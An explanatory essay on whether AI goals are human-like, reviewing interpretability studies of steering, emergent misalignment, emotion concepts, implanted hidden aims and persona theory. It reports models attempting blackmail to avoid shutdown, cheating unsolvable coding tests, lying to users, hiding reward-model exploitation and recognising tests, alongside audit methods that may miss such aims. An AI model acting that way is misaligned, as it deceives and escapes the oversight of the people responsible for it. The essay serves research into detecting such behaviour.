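A representation is goal-relevant if it helps determine which outcomes a model's behaviour favours. Suppose the recipe model plans menus for a restaurant. One feature is active on stories about stingy chefs, and strengthening it makes the model write such stories but doesn't change its menus. A second feature is never active on text about money, but strengthening it makes every menu cheaper, whether the model swaps beef for lentils, shrinks the portions or uses up leftovers. Only the second feature is goal-relevant, although a search for the label "stinginess" would find the first.

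A representation can also affect outcomes without making the model favour them. If a model lost its feature for eggs, its cake recipes would produce collapsed cakes, but the model wouldn't be aiming for that result. A good test is therefore to change a representation, check that the model is still competent, and see whether it shifts towards the same outcome by different means.

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, manipulation, treachery and biding one's time. The last was active on passages about people who wait years for revenge, which shows only that the model was trained on text about such people. Steering gave stronger evidence. When the researchers set the secrecy feature to five times its highest normal value, Claude wrote a plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user. When asked to forget a word, which it can't do, Claude normally claimed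 to have forgotten it. When the researchers strengthened a feature for internal conflict, Claude revealed the word and admitted that it couldn't forget it.

The researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of these features. A model trained on many stories of betrayal is likely to represent betrayal, and a model could use a feature for dangerous AI while explaining that it is itself harmless. They thought it was more important to find out when these features are active.

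A later experiment shows that representing a concept can be very different from having a goal. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The researchers used the J-lens, which lists words the model is disposed to say. It showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" before the model wrote anything, but the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

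The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model called the scenario a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. In most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds. "Leverage" therefore marked an option the model had represented, and the model's choice depended partly on whether it also represented the situation as a test.

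### The villain behind the bad advice

Emergent misalignment is more informative about goals because nobody designs the result. A model trained further on a narrow set of bad answers becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced this effect by training GPT-4o on incorrect answers to 6,000 questions from a single field, such as car maintenance. When they asked the model for quick ways to make money, its first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

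To find out what had changed, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after the additional training and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and selected the ten that made it most malicious. Turning these features down also made the retrained models less malicious.

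The most influential of the ten features was active on speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to make a chatbot play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues called it the toxic persona feature. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned and aligned models they examined. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

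Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to give bad car advice, so training on bad car advice strengthens that character along with its other habits. Someone who described the training data as "wrong answers about cars" would not have predicted a bank robbery, because that description leaves out a familiar concept, the villain.

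"Villain" is still only a rough description of what the models became. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more false statements, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce false statements. Each retrained model had its own pattern of misbehaviour, and steering with any single feature did not reproduce any of these patterns.

Other evidence suggests that the characters existed before the harmful training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, and steering with a single feature made as many as 62 percent of answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they retrieved stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona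 Subspace* (2026) describes extracting the relevant directions before any harmful training, so the directions can't simply be a result of that training.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival account, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct and stable. If so, the trained model would behave less coherently than a villain, and knowing about villains would help less in predicting its behavior. The paper proposes training a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires in each character's voice as it did before. If the assistant still became malicious, a switch of character would be enough to explain the effect.

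### Desperation, calm and other emotion concepts

Emotions can change what someone is willing to do to reach a goal. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that play a similar role in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotion words. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed from each direction the main directions of variation in unemotional text.

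They also had the model choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and rated each activity using Elo, the scoring system used in chess. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would then choose that activity over a previously equal rival about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". These directions therefore affect the model's stated preferences as well as the tone of its writing.

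They affect its actions too. Sofroniew and colleagues used a blackmail scenario like the one above with an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test too often. In one variant of the scenario, the model normally blackmailed 22 percent of the time. This rose to 72 percent when they added the "desperate" direction at 5 percent of the typical length of an activation. Subtracting that direction, or adding "calm" at the same strength, reduced the rate to zero.

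A similar change occurred on coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, where the model could admit defeat or cheat the tests. It cheated about 5 percent of the time with "desperate" strongly suppressed and about 70 percent with it strongly boosted. Blackmail and cheating on a test have little in common except that both are drastic ways out of a difficult situation, as the word "desperate" suggests. In one example of cheating under "desperate" steering, nothing in the model's writing sounded desperate, so someone reading only the text would have missed the influence.

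Other emotions had less obvious effects. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail. A little anger increased it, but with a lot of anger, the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed moral doubt less often.

The arrangement of the directions resembles human ratings of emotions. For 45 emotions that also appear in a study of people, the main axis correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people find each emotion, and the next at 0.66 with how intense they find it. That agreement is weak evidence of human-like psychology, because the words and the stories came from human culture. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a similar test in which averaged word vectors, which represent each word by the same numbers in every context, also identified the emotion in a text. The result fell by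 only about one point when texts that named the emotion or used a synonym were removed. The ability to read emotions from Claude's activations may therefore reflect the vocabulary of the stories. This criticism doesn't account for the steering results, which are separate evidence.

Claude's emotion concepts also differ from emotions in people. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in the assistant. The directions represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and they work the same way for the user, the assistant or a character in a story. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that an emotion in an animal also reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and that Anthropic's results show no such reorganisation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes the results as evidence of emotion concepts but not of complete artificial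 emotions. A familiar concept can therefore have an unfamiliar role, and someone who expects a model's desperation to fade slowly, as a person's would, may predict its behaviour badly.

Even the right word may not identify the right representation. Claude Haiku 4.5 has two "desperation" features, but only one led to blackmail when strengthened.

### Models with implanted aims

Nobody knows for certain what goals an ordinary model has, so researchers have trained models to have particular aims and checked whether others can discover them. Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic built the best-known example in 2025. They used invented documents to teach a chatbot that reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the chatbot to satisfy many of these biases while hiding that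 it was doing so.

Human teams first investigated the model, and AI investigators have done so since. Earlier successes depended on access to the training data. SAEs helped AI investigators only when the SAEs' training text included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed that SAEs trained on generic text gave no reliable advantage. These SAEs had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented the idea connecting the habits. An investigator could have labelled every habit correctly without learning the goal.

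NLAs, which turn activations into written descriptions, did better. With an NLA, AI investigators could find the underlying aim without seeing the training data. Descriptions from a later layer, however, mentioned particular biases but not the idea behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions relied on a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructed activations only slightly worse, so most of the information is in their ordinary meaning.

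The J-lens showed traces of the same aim. The words "reward" and "bias" were among its top 25 words as the model began to answer, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared there for a comparison model without the aim.

A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers gave it ordinary coding requests and made its answer begin with "I", the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". These words were already common after the model had read documents about cheating but before it had practised cheating. At that stage, they might have reflected what the model had learned about cheating rather than an aim to cheat.

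Editing a description gives better evidence that its words matter for what a model pursues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed what the model represented as rewarded, and it became much more likely to give an odd number. However, small differences in the prompt could also alter the original behaviour.

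### From human concepts to human goals

These findings suggest a reassuring argument that a model's goals should be human-like, or at least understandable to people. A model can only aim at things it represents, so its goals consist of its concepts, and people share most of those concepts.

A system can favour an outcome without representing it. If a recipe model is trained on diners' ratings, and diners give higher ratings to recipes with more steps, the model might learn a habit of adding steps. It would reliably produce long recipes, but it might have no representation of length as something to aim for. In that case, researchers who looked for the goal among the model's concepts would not find it, and they could predict the behaviour only by understanding the procedure that produces it.

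Such habits are also less likely to show up in words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept writing fluent Spanish after researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The researchers warn that a model might carry out a misaligned behaviour just as automatically after enough practice. In one training experiment, they taught Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain relevant ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it to ask for a reflection. Its honesty improved even when nobody interrupted.

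On a test of whether the model would admit to having made up a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The score rose back to 0.22 when the researchers removed the directions for words such as "honestly" and "ethical", so most of the improvement depended on concepts the model could put into words. On a test with deceptive instructions, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 but rose only to 0.23 after a similar removal, so nearly half of that improvement came from something outside the researchers' list of words or something the lens couldn't detect.

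The next step, that most of the concepts are familiar, has fairly good support among the features and neurons that researchers have described. But even a small share of foreign concepts could affect a much larger share of goals. If 1 percent of a model's concepts are foreign and a goal depends on ten concepts chosen independently, the chance that at least one is foreign is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. For a goal that depends on 50 concepts, it is about 39 percent. Real goals don't draw on concepts at random, though, and a foreign concept may hardly affect the goal it belongs to.

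A goal may be unfamiliar even if every concept in it is familiar. People understand chocolate, reward models and concealment, but probably no person has ever wanted to please an imaginary set of reward models by adding chocolate to recipes. A goal can also be unfamiliar because of how it weighs familiar concerns. A restaurant manager and the recipe model might both care about the guests' enjoyment and about waste, but if the model cared a thousand times more about waste, it might serve only leftovers. People could understand either goal once someone had described it, so these cases are evidence against the goals being human-like, but not against their being understandable.

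A slight difference in a concept's boundaries can be more serious, because a model that searches for the best option may seek out the cases where the difference matters. Suppose the recipe model judges menus as people do in 999 cases out of 1,000, but wildly overrates the remaining one, so that any misjudged menu beats every good one. If it picks a menu at random, it goes wrong 0.1 percent of the time. If it compares *n* random menus and takes the one it rates highest, it goes wrong whenever at least one misjudged menu is among them:

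chance of a bad choice = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Menus compared | Chance of a bad choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The model's concept of a good menu is the same in every row, and only the amount of searching changes. A test on a hundred random menus would probably miss the problem, while a model that searched thousands would almost certainly run into it. The result depends on the model greatly overrating the odd menus. If it underrated them, more searching would not make its choices worse, and small errors would have little effect. For a concept such as harm, nobody knows which kind of error a model makes.

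### What the searches could have found

The evidence for familiar goals is also limited because researchers mostly looked for familiar things. Sofroniew and colleagues began with human words for emotions, so they could not have discovered an emotion-like state that has no human name. In the study of the model that cheated on code, researchers counted words from a list about deception. The implanted aims are all human ones, since someone had to think of each one and write the training data for it. Finding such an aim shows that a tool can detect aims of that kind, but it is little evidence about whether the tool would detect a foreign one.

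Expectations can misdirect a search even when the answer is ordinary. In the audits of the model with the hidden aim, AI investigators that could search all the training data did worse than those limited to the earliest part. The invented documents were in that part, but the investigators with full access seemed to assume that the trouble came from later training and looked mainly there.

Some methods don't need a human label to start with. Wang and colleagues ranked all 2.1 million features by how much their activity had changed, regardless of what the features meant, and features for familiar characters still came out near the top. They repeated the ranking using only the training data, without the prompts that elicit misbehaviour, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were again among the top 100.

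However, the researchers then used human categories to select the ten features, measuring how much each one increased malicious or illegal answers. A feature that shifted the model towards an outcome with no human name would have scored poorly and been excluded. The SAE was also trained on GPT-4o's original training text, so it probably had no feature for any concept that arose later. Wang and colleagues point out that theirs was an easy case, because the misbehaviour was already known, easy to measure and the result of brief training.

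NLAs also work without a list of concepts to look for, and they have revealed things researchers hadn't thought to ask about. But their output is always in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model might hold some information it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that researchers have planted in it. They don't know whether an NLA would detect a danger stored in that form, though they have seen no sign of the problem in their audits.

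Emergent misalignment itself is a better reply. The researchers chose the bad advice but not the broader change that followed, which could have been bizarre. Instead, the model began to sound like a stock villain. The 44 prompts and the grading favoured familiar kinds of misbehaviour, but in at least this case an unplanned disposition had a recognisable source.

A fairer search would begin with the model's choices. Researchers could record its preferences among thousands of outcomes, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with 64 activities, and have people predict new choices from the best written description of those preferences. A separate network would learn to predict the same choices from examples alone. If the network did much better than the people, researchers could look for the features that account for the difference and try to teach them to people. A goal that people still couldn't learn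 would be a serious candidate for a foreign one.

### Human characters or alien drives

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory of why language models might have human-like goals. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Users therefore interact with something like a character in a story the model is writing. If this is right, reasoning about human psychology should help predict what the assistant will do, and stories about admirable AI in the training text should improve the assistant. As an example of human-like behavior, Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes Claude telling employees that it would deliver snacks in person, dressed in a blazer and tie.

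The persona features and the emotion concepts both fit this account. Emotion directions had similar activity before and after post-training, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The model's preferences before and after post-training were also closely related, except that the post-trained model was less willing to do harmful tasks.

Other results suggest that the assistant is more than one character among many. When a user mentions taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and feeling no pain, the J-lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the user has finished the message. In the version without post-training, the lens shows words about pain and feeling. When researchers force Sonnet to choose an option it disfavours, the lens shows "BUT", even though the model usually goes on to defend that choice. Post-training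 therefore seems to give the assistant's own assessments a special place in the model, but those assessments are still easy to understand.

Human-like goals could also be bad. A model that resembles a villain is easier to understand than one with an alien goal, but it isn't necessarily safer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the leading proponents of the view that AI will have alien goals, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training selects for behaviour but doesn't determine which preferences produce it. Their main comparison is with evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but gave them tastes for things like sweetness and sex, which people later satisfied with sugar-free sweeteners and contraception. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise acquire drives that lead to helpful behaviour during training but very different behaviour once it has more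 power and options. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think learning from human text prevents this, because a model can learn to predict kind people without becoming kind, just as an actor can learn to imitate drunks without getting drunk.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require alien concepts. A taste for sweetness is easy to describe, but someone who knew only that evolution rewards reproduction could hardly have predicted it, or the sugar-free drinks it led to. Even if a dictionary captured all of a model's features and every one was familiar, much of their concern would remain. The comparison with evolution is weak in one respect, because evolution couldn't use descriptions of its aim to shape people's brains, whereas language models learn from a vast number of descriptions of what people value. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that knowing what people value is different from valuing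 it.

The two sides disagree most clearly about whether the assistant character's goals are the only ones in the system. If they are, the findings about personas bear directly on what the model will do. If something else in the network selects which character to play, based on goals of its own, those findings describe only the character. The experiments so far haven't ruled this out, but they haven't found anything that does this either.

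The answer could also change with training. *The persona selection model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the question of whether models will remain like characters as developers use more reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of imitation. One reader compares this with the AI 2027 scenario, in which training for agency begins to have a large effect as it starts to use more computation than pretraining. AlphaZero's chess ideas were new to grandmasters, which makes a drift away from human-like behaviour plausible.

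Researchers could look for this drift by saving copies of a model throughout a long reinforcement learning run. For each copy, they would measure how well persona and emotion features predict its choices in situations absent from its training. If the persona account holds, those features should remain good predictors. If the model is acquiring drives of its own, the predictions should get worse while its choices remain consistent.
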